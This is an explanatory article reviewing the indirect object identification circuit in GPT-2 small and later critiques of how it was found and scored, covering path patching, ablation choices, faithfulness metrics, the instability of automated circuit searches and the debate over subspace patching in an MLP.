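# Critiques and re-examinations of Kevin Wang's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit

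## What did Wang and his co-authors claim about GPT-2 small, and how did they test it?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of finishing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once, "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this reliably. Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt investigated how in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted those heads into seven classes, and described an algorithm that the heads carry out together. A circuit is a set of components like this, with the connections between them. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023.

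The paper is a work of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Most detailed explanations at the time were of toy models. In a review under Redwood Research's companion post on the forum LessWrong, Lawrence Chan counted the paper among the first attempts to explain a nontrivial behaviour inside a real language model.

Later researchers made most use of the list of heads, because it gave them a known answer against which to test new methods for finding circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) compared the output of a search algorithm, ACDC, with the list and reported that all nine heads in one recovered circuit were among the 26. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) still calls IOI a canonical benchmark. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present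 *CircuitKIT*, a software library with thirteen circuit-finding algorithms, seven of which they have validated only on GPT-2 and IOI. An error in the original circuit would therefore distort the assessment of many methods.

### The model and the task

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a long vector, the residual stream, and each of its 12 layers adds something to that vector. A layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights to its own position and the earlier ones, reads from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. It "attends" most to the positions with the largest weights. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's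 vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", and END is the last token, "to". Wang and his co-authors generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with names drawn from a set of 100 first names, and places and objects from a short list. They used both orders of the two names in the opening clause.

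Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that partly reproduces the analysis, explains that a difference of 3.5 means the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one (e^3.5 ≈ 33). The logit difference doesn't measure how likely the model is to predict a name at all. The average probability of the IO token was only 49%, because words like "the" or "them" can also follow. According to Chan, who helped with the replies to the ICLR reviewers, the paper at first blurred this distinction, and the authors fixed it after a reviewer criticized it.

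### One prompt through the circuit

The circuit first detects the repeated name at S2, the second "John". Duplicate token heads at that position attend back to S1 and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads also detect the repetition, but indirectly. Previous token heads have already copied information about "John" onto the word after S1, here "went", and the induction heads attend from S2 to that word. Earlier research had found that induction heads continue repeated patterns by raising the score of "B" after "A B ... A". In the IOI circuit, their output acts as a pointer to S1, but Wang and his co-authors did not work out how.

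S-inhibition heads then carry the signal to the end of the sentence. At END, they attend mainly to S2 and write into the vector that the name mover heads use to compute where to attend. This input reduces the weight the name movers put on "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" (an average weight of 0.59) and copy that name to the output. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and his co-authors fed them name tokens directly. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

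| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | S1+1 | Copy the name S onto the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | S2 | Attend to S1 and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction | 4 | S2 | Attend to S1+1 and point back to S1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | END | Steer the name movers away from S |
| Name mover | 3 | END | Attend to IO and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | END | Attend to names and lower their scores |
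| Backup name mover | 8 | END | Copy names when the name movers are out of action |

(The abstract on the conference record, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), gives 28 heads. The preprint lists 26, the count that later work uses.)

The last two classes in the table fit this account less well. Negative name movers push against the correct answer, and the authors speculated that they help the model hedge, reducing its loss when it is wrong. The authors were surprised to find that disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads started to do the copying. They kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects, above an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 2%. Four of these behave much like name movers. The other four behave in various ways, and one of them attends to S2 and writes against the name there.

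From all this the paper draws an algorithm in three steps:

1. Identify all previous names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Step 2 is the important one because it implies that the model should struggle with any prompt that repeats both names. Wang and his co-authors tried some such prompts, as described below, and later researchers tried more.

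### Patching and ablation

Nearly all the evidence for this account comes from interventions on the running model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching, in which the researcher saves the model's internal activations on one prompt, then runs the model on another prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, those activations carry something that differs between the two prompts. Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one tests whether a component is necessary, while patching from clean into corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Backup heads complicate these tests, because when either of two parts can do a job, disabling one makes it look unimportant.

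An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so Wang and his co-authors introduced path patching to isolate a head's direct influence. Path patching changes what one head sends to chosen receivers and freezes all the other heads in between. Working backwards, they first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, which identified the name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers, which identified the S-inhibition heads, and continued this way towards the input. The replacement activations came from ABC prompts, which are the same sentences with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no repeated name, so they have no single right answer.

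Patching also allowed the authors to ask what the S-inhibition heads transmit. They built prompts in which the position of S1, the identity of the repeated name, or both were reversed, and patched in the S-inhibition outputs from those. With both reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the name gave 1.77. The results fit a simple sum,

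logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 when the name is random. The name movers thus avoid a place in the sentence more than they avoid a particular name, a detail that the three-step algorithm leaves out.

Ablation removes a component's information rather than replacing it with information from a chosen prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its value on another prompt drawn from such a set. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resample ablation inserts many real ones and averages their effects. Wang and his co-authors found zero ablation noisy and chose mean ablation, averaging over ABC prompts from the same template.

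Wang and his co-authors first ablated heads using average activations over IOI prompts, which misled them, according to Redwood Research's companion post. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to do almost nothing. Because every IOI prompt repeats a name, the averages removed information about which name was repeated but kept the useful information that one was. With ABC averages, the same heads turned out to matter a great deal.

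### The three tests

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference on IOI prompts. To compute F(C), Wang and his co-authors mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. They left all MLPs intact.

**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit alone performs as well as the model, so the gap between F(M) and F(C) should be small. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Later papers quote this figure, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that it changes with the ablation method. It is also an average over prompts, so overshoots on some prompts cancel shortfalls on others. Chan noted that the circuit does not do well on the average *absolute* gap between circuit and model.

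**Completeness** means that the circuit isn't missing anything. If any subset K of the circuit's heads is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the two should still perform alike, so the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small for every K. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the authors tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when the authors built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, and the circuit failed the test. That difference is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The damaging subsets mixed heads from several classes, for example two name movers with two induction heads and a previous token head, and the authors could not say what they had missed.

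**Minimality** requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set of other heads K such that removing the head on top of K noticeably changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed, but small effects were enough. One duplicate token head shifted the logit difference by 1.30, while two of the backup heads shifted it by 0.04, about 1% of the total. The test also counts changes in either direction. With the other two name movers already removed, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the head still passed.

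A comparison in the paper shows that faithfulness alone proves little. The authors assembled a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and only two heads each from the duplicate token and induction classes. It was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete but did not show this for the full one. Both did similarly badly under the greedy search, so the case for preferring the larger circuit rests on the two milder completeness tests.

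The authors also tried to use their explanation to make the model fail. If the model works by removing repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With such a sentence, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the wrong name scored higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated "John" instead did not hurt performance. This is decent support for duplicate detection, although the authors conceded that one could find such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the model processes them.

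### What the authors conceded

Wang and his co-authors acknowledged several gaps in their account, the largest of which is the MLPs. Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the later MLPs has little effect, but ablating all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The model therefore needs them, but the circuit does not describe what they do. The paper also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, what the layer norms (rescaling steps between components) contribute, or why backup heads exist. The authors guessed that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, the random disabling of parts during training. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, lists most of these as open problems, along with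 Conmy's remark that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task by composing MLPs.

In the companion post, the team called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they had picked a crisp task that they expected to be able to explain, and they warned that it was probably unrepresentative. The logit difference varied between prompts with a standard deviation of around 40%, which they could not explain well. They thought it likely that each template used a subtly different circuit and that theirs was just the most active one across the set.

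Variengien later tested the circuit with the harsher method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The method treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be swapped for those of other inputs without changing the behaviour, and tests that claim by making the swaps. With all MLPs allowed on the circuit's paths, 50% of the logit difference remained. With a stricter specification of which paths could carry information, 22% remained. Both figures were very noisy. Variengien said they were lower than the earlier 87% because resampling destroys more than averaging does, and because causal scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the paper had tested whole heads. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to put the paper's claims in serious doubt.

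## Would other experimental choices have given the same circuit and the same score?

Wang and his co-authors made many small decisions in finding the circuit's 26 heads and scoring it at 87%, such as which names to change, what to replace an activation with, and how to average the results. Most of these decisions had reasonable alternatives, which later researchers tried both in searching for the heads and in scoring the finished circuit.

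### Finding the heads

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search with plain activation patching. For each head, they corrupted an IOI prompt, restored that head's output from the clean run, and measured how far the model recovered the right answer. They used 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

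They corrupted S2 in two ways. In name swapping, they replaced it with the IO name, so that "John gave a drink to" became "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer became "John". The result is still an ordinary IOI sentence. In Gaussian noising, they kept the words and added large random numbers to the vector that represents S2 at the model's input. They also compared two measures, the probability of the IO name and the logit difference.

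| Corruption | Measure | Name movers | S-inhibition | Negative name movers | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swapping | Probability | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Name swapping | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

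(Zhang and Nanda looked for two induction heads, where the full circuit has four. They also looked for two duplicate token heads. With probability as the measure, noise revealed one of them and name swapping neither.)

Every head Zhang and Nanda detected was already in Wang's circuit. This is only partly reassuring, because a threshold of two standard deviations detects only the largest effects and would miss a weak head that the original search had also missed. The experimental choices mattered more for how much of the circuit was found. No combination in the table finds more than one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. They concluded that finding the whole circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

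Noise probably gives misleading results because it puts the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In clean runs, the name movers gave IO an average attention weight of 0.58. Name swapping preserved this pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Under noise, the name movers split their attention between IO (0.26) and S1 (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference (0.49, where 1 is full recovery), compared with all of it after name swapping (1.04). Noise also made one duplicate token head look harmful, although that head helps with the task.

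Measuring probability can miss negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, because a probability can't fall below zero. After name swapping, the model gave the original IO name an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The cut-off for detection was a drop of 0.027. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), one of the two negative name movers, caused a drop of 0.022 and went undetected. With ABC prompts as the corruption, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither negative head was detected, though both were still detectable using the logit difference.

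The choice of token to corrupt had the clearest effect. When Zhang and Nanda changed S1 and IO instead of S2, almost every combination of methods found all three name movers. They suggest that the two corruptions trace different information. Replacing S2 with the IO name changes which of the two names is the answer. Replacing S1 and IO changes the names themselves, which exposes the heads that carry them.

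They recommend swapping names rather than adding noise wherever suitable replacement words exist, measuring the logit difference rather than probability, and trying several choices of which token to corrupt. The logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the score of every name equally. Wang and his co-authors had already used replacement names and the logit difference, so the recommendations largely support their search method.

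### Scoring the circuit

Their scoring has held up less well. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit by ablation.

| Choice | Options | Wang and co-authors' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
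| Value | Zero, noise, mean or resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Remove clean information, or restore it to a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set | Ablate the circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

A node is a component, such as a head, and an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. The three authors compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

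They then re-scored the IOI circuit, changing one choice at a time. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the gap was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at all token positions, ignoring the positions in the circuit's description, also lowered the score. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.

The result for edges at the specified positions worried Miller and colleagues most. Wang and his co-authors describe their circuit as heads joined by particular connections at particular tokens, but their test ablated whole heads. A head in the circuit could therefore still send its output to any later head in the circuit, even if the description doesn't connect them. For instance, the previous token heads could still send output directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues cut the undescribed connections, the median score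 rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit as described favors "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 small does. The missing connections must on balance work against the right answer, and the explanation doesn't account for them.

Three further details moved the score:

- It rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts behind each average. The original test used about seven per template. Miller and his co-authors suspect that an average over so few prompts still carries traces of particular wrong names.
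- It was higher for prompts in BABA order ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than in ABBA order, where the IO name comes first.
- It varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the ratio of circuit to full model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. The ratios for the separate prompts are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and his co-authors used the ratio of averages. Averaging the ratios instead gave substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit.

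The example also shows a flaw in per-prompt ratios. The circuit misses the model's logit difference by exactly 1 on both prompts, but its ratio looks far worse on the second because the model's logit difference there is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most of the extreme scores arise this way. On three tasks, including IOI on GPT-2 small, they found that prompts where the model's preference was weak tended to have worse ratios but smaller gaps between circuit and model. They called the variation between prompts largely benign.

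That explains the outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. It explains less well the spread in the middle half of the scores, and it doesn't explain the median above 100%, which a few extreme values cannot produce. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits that their own algorithm had found, rather than the one that Wang and his co-authors assembled by hand.

### Does the ablation decide which circuit is correct?

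Miller and colleagues go further and conclude from these results that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because the ablation is part of the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose workings they know completely, because a tool called Tracr compiled a written program directly into its weights. The model, called X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

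In this model, the attention head in the second layer uses its edge from the input only to learn the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and the model works as before. The edge is therefore left out of the circuit under resample ablation but included under zero ablation, which erases the position information and breaks the model.

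The paper that introduced ACDC tested three search algorithms based on resampling but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it perfectly. Miller and his co-authors scored them against the resample-ablation circuit instead and made all three work on edges. Each algorithm then recovered the circuit perfectly.

For IOI, two of the six choices follow from the circuit's original description. The circuit is defined by connections at particular token positions, so a test should ablate edges and distinguish between positions. Miller and his co-authors make the same point. The median well above 100% came from tests with these settings, so it is a real criticism of the circuit rather than just one of many possible scores.

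The right replacement value depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. Zero ablation suits the question of how the model produces "Mary" from scratch, including how it predicts that a name should come next. Averages over ABC prompts keep whatever those prompts share with IOI prompts, so they suit the narrower question of how the model picks between two names. Wang and his co-authors were asking the narrower question, so "undefined" is too strong a word for their circuit.

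The difference between mean and resample ablation is harder to settle this way, because both aim to remove the same information. The X-Proportion model doesn't help either, since a mean taken at each position would preserve position just as resampling does.

Variengien changed two of these choices at once in a causal scrubbing re-test, by resampling activations and separating paths, and at most half of the logit difference remained. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and nobody has a short description of them.

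In that test, being stricter about connections went with a lower score, whereas edge ablation had raised it. The 87% has no simple correction, because the direction of the error depends on the rest of the method.

### Do search algorithms settle on one circuit?

Wang and his co-authors found their circuit by hand, but most researchers now use algorithms that score every edge and keep the best. If GPT-2 small had a single circuit for IOI, these algorithms should find roughly the same edges each time.

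An edge's importance changes from prompt to prompt, which is part of the difficulty. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a popular fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. When they repeated the search on randomly redrawn prompts, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). That average covers three models and three tasks, not IOI alone.

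Better scoring removes some of this instability. Wu and colleagues developed a scoring method whose circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as those of the leading alternative, and often more. But the method could not remove the differences between templates. In both models they examined, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, prompts with different wording or structure engaged different edges.

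Franco and colleagues looked at what those differences consist of in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt, without patching. In GPT-2 small the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, ABBA and BABA, and the 15 wordings they tried made no clear difference within a group. Name mover 9.9 appears in both but receives markedly different signals. In BABA prompts, earlier heads mark the IO name as the second item in a pair. In ABBA prompts it comes first, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive.)

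This supports the original team's suspicion that their circuit was an average over several circuits. It may also help explain why BABA prompts score higher, although nobody has tested that link. The heads in the traced circuits still overlapped strongly with those that patching methods had found, including the heads in the original circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits. They ran the search once, then again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result. The two resulting subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the model's total. Both chose the right name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Over 20 such runs, the average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in every result.

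They extracted three of those 11 edges as a subgraph, which still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is one of Wang's negative name movers, which lower the scores of names. The three edges give the head no information about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. If so, the subgraph gets the right answer by counting names, without S-inhibition heads or ordinary name movers.

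The bar in these experiments was low. A subgraph passed a prompt if it gave the IO name a higher probability than the other name, by any margin, and the ablations mostly set other edges to zero. Wang and his co-authors had asked for the same logit difference as the full model, with averages in place of the missing heads. Chen and colleagues report some results under tougher conditions, and there the circuits agree more:

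- With a search method called Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 0.06 when the search aimed only at the right name. When it aimed to match the model's whole output distribution, the figure was 0.34.
- With ACDC, they varied the arbitrary order in which the algorithm visits heads. The circuits had 174 edges in common out of 608 when activations from other prompts filled the gaps, compared with 302 out of 6,951 under zero ablation.

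So a demanding test narrows the field of candidates, though none of these tests reduced it to one.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, set out to find out whether two competent analysts would submit the same explanation of a system under the European Union's AI Act. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation, corruption, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed on IOI in GPT-2 small, taking every setting from published work. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

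A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the computation happens and how widely it is spread. Pairs of circuits got different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

Much of that disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. So the searches detect something real about the model, but two analysts using different settings could still easily contradict each other.

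Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a token-sequence copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but edges specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

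Mahale concluded that the IOI circuits were not interchangeable in this sense. Pairs of circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts barely more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, so they had little mechanism to share. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so low agreement between them means only that their few errors fell on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied on a more direct test, which moves edges and internal activations from one condition to another. Mahale did not run that test on the IOI circuits.

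## If patching a direction changes the answer, does the model use that direction?

The searches described so far look for whole heads and the connections between them. But the S-inhibition heads send the name movers both a signal for the position of the repeated name and a weaker one for its identity. An obvious next step is to look for the position signal alone, as a single direction in the model's activations.

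Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, took that step and found two such directions. Patching either one moves the answer, yet they concluded that GPT-2 small uses only one of them. Their criticism concerns a method of searching inside components. They took Wang's head-level circuit as given and used it to check what the method found. (They later used it to evaluate sparse autoencoders as well.)

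### Patching along a direction

Subspace patching replaces only the part of a component's activation that lies along a chosen direction, or a few directions. Let *a* be the component's activation on the current prompt, *a′* its activation on a second prompt, and *v* a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

a_patched = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v.

The bracket measures how much the two activations differ along *v*. If they don't differ, the patch does nothing.

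Researchers can't test every direction because there are infinitely many. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by gradient descent. The researcher picks a property, such as the order of the two names, and patches between pairs of prompts. Training adjusts the direction until the model answers as if the property had come from the second prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system. Patching individual neurons is the special case that leaves the coordinates unchanged.

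Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on several hundred pairs of IOI prompts. The training rewarded only the right change in the two names' logits and used no information about heads. They tested the result on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data.

### A pathway that ordinary prompts leave idle

Patching a direction changes the answer only if the activation along it differs between the two prompts and a change along it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that these properties can come from two unrelated directions. A *causally disconnected* direction varies with the input but doesn't affect anything later in the model, while a *dormant* direction can change the output but stays roughly constant on ordinary prompts. Patching along either one alone has little or no effect. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected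 direction to change the value of the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the network runs on x = 1 and the patch comes from x′ = 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along the mixed direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead:

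1. Along v, the two activations measure 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. The patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is the same, although the third unit still holds 1. The change came through the second unit, which is 0 on every ordinary input. An equal mix has the largest effect, because the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α sin α, where α is the angle of the mix, and that product peaks at 45°.

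MLPs have many directions that can form such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer cannot affect its output. The MLP can also write along almost any direction in the residual stream, including ones it doesn't normally use. If it sits between two heads that communicate, its input also contains the signal passed between them. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect almost any MLP in that position to have a mixed direction that changes the answer when patched, whatever the MLP computes.

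### Two directions in layer 8

The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers, in layers 9 and 10. Wang and his co-authors had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at the END position, once on the MLP's hidden activations and once on the residual stream after layer 8.

They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names and measured the fractional logit difference decrease, which is 1 minus the ratio of the patched logit difference to the original. At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% it removes the model's preference for the IO name, and at 200% it completely reverses that preference. They also report interchange accuracy (in brackets below), the share of prompts on which the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name.

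| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP direction behaves like the mixed direction in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part eliminates most of the patch's effect. Patching the whole MLP, which includes everything along that direction, slightly *helps* the model give the right name. The direction's two parts are nearly equal in length (0.65 and 0.75), and the disconnected part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the connected one. The MLP's output hardly affects where the name movers attend in ordinary runs, but affects it strongly after the patch.

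As a further control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained DAS on the random MLP's hidden activations, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so a successful patch here is weak evidence of what the real one has learned. Using 100 dimensions instead of one did not solve the problem. The effect in the MLP was 62%, but it fell to 17% when they patched the connected and disconnected parts separately but at the same time.

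The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. This comparison is looser than the one for the MLP, because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if it could directly affect where the three name movers attend, which is why the "disconnected" part still has an effect of 13.9%.

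The stronger evidence concerns which heads write and read the signal. Only the S-inhibition heads write different amounts along this direction for the two name orders. The direction is also close to the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS had no access to the list of heads, so these results support Wang's account of the S-inhibition signal.

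The effects were also similar in size, although the experiments used different sentence templates. Wang's reversal of the position signal in the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 128%, and patching the whole residual stream lowered it by 123.6%.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", mainly because the definition would also rule out directions that everyone accepts. They return to the toy network and split its faithful direction, the third unit, into the part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching the whole direction gives 5. Patching only the first part gives 1.8, which is a loss of four fifths of the effect, so the third unit would also count as an illusion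 under the test used on the MLP direction.

The figure of 1.8 is correct for those numbers, but it uses a connected part of length about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Neither paper gives the calculation at unit length. The rescaled connected part is (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along it gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so nothing is lost.

The same calculation for the mixed direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and, again, 5 with it. The output depends on only one combination of the three units, so the connected parts of both directions lie along the same line. Both directions pass the test with rescaling to unit length and fail without it, so this toy network can't settle the dispute.

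In a footnote, Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that the original code rescaled the parts, and they say this makes the illusory effect even larger. In the toy network, however, rescaling shrinks the gap between the full direction and its connected part from 3.2 to 0. The footnote is probably based on their shortcut formula for the gap, which multiplies the two parts together and gives a result that rises from 3.2 to 8 when both have unit length. But the formula applies only when the parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they no longer do.

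The test can distinguish directions in GPT-2 small because the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so two directions can have quite different connected parts.

Their broader point about geometry is more convincing. Real inputs produce activations in only some regions of the available space, and those regions can extend along dimensions that later layers ignore. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part. Wu, Geiger and colleagues agree that mixed directions will be common in MLPs, but they regard them as facts about how networks represent things and would find well-supported examples interesting as evidence of hidden causal structure.

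Makelov and colleagues had partly conceded this. If one rotates the toy network's coordinates, the mixed direction takes over the role of the third unit. One could also say that the network contains two pathways that cancel. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −4 and patching along the mixed direction changes it by +4, so the two effects cancel when someone patches the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues prefer to say that the MLP is not involved, partly because heads and MLPs have proved to be sensible units of analysis, and partly because near-perfect cancellation in every MLP between two communicating heads would be a strange coincidence. The best evidence for their view is the random MLP, which shows that the geometry alone can produce a working direction.

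### Did DAS find anything in the MLP?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that the patch failed to find any relevant structure, so there was no result to explain. It flipped the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, in a model that gets about 91% of them right, while their own work with DAS had reached accuracies of around 85%. They also distrust the fractional measure, because it shows a decrease of about 50% when a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

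The model in that example has almost no preference to begin with. GPT-2 small's logit difference on these prompts averages about 3.3, so reducing it by 46.7% cuts the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large change for one direction in one component.

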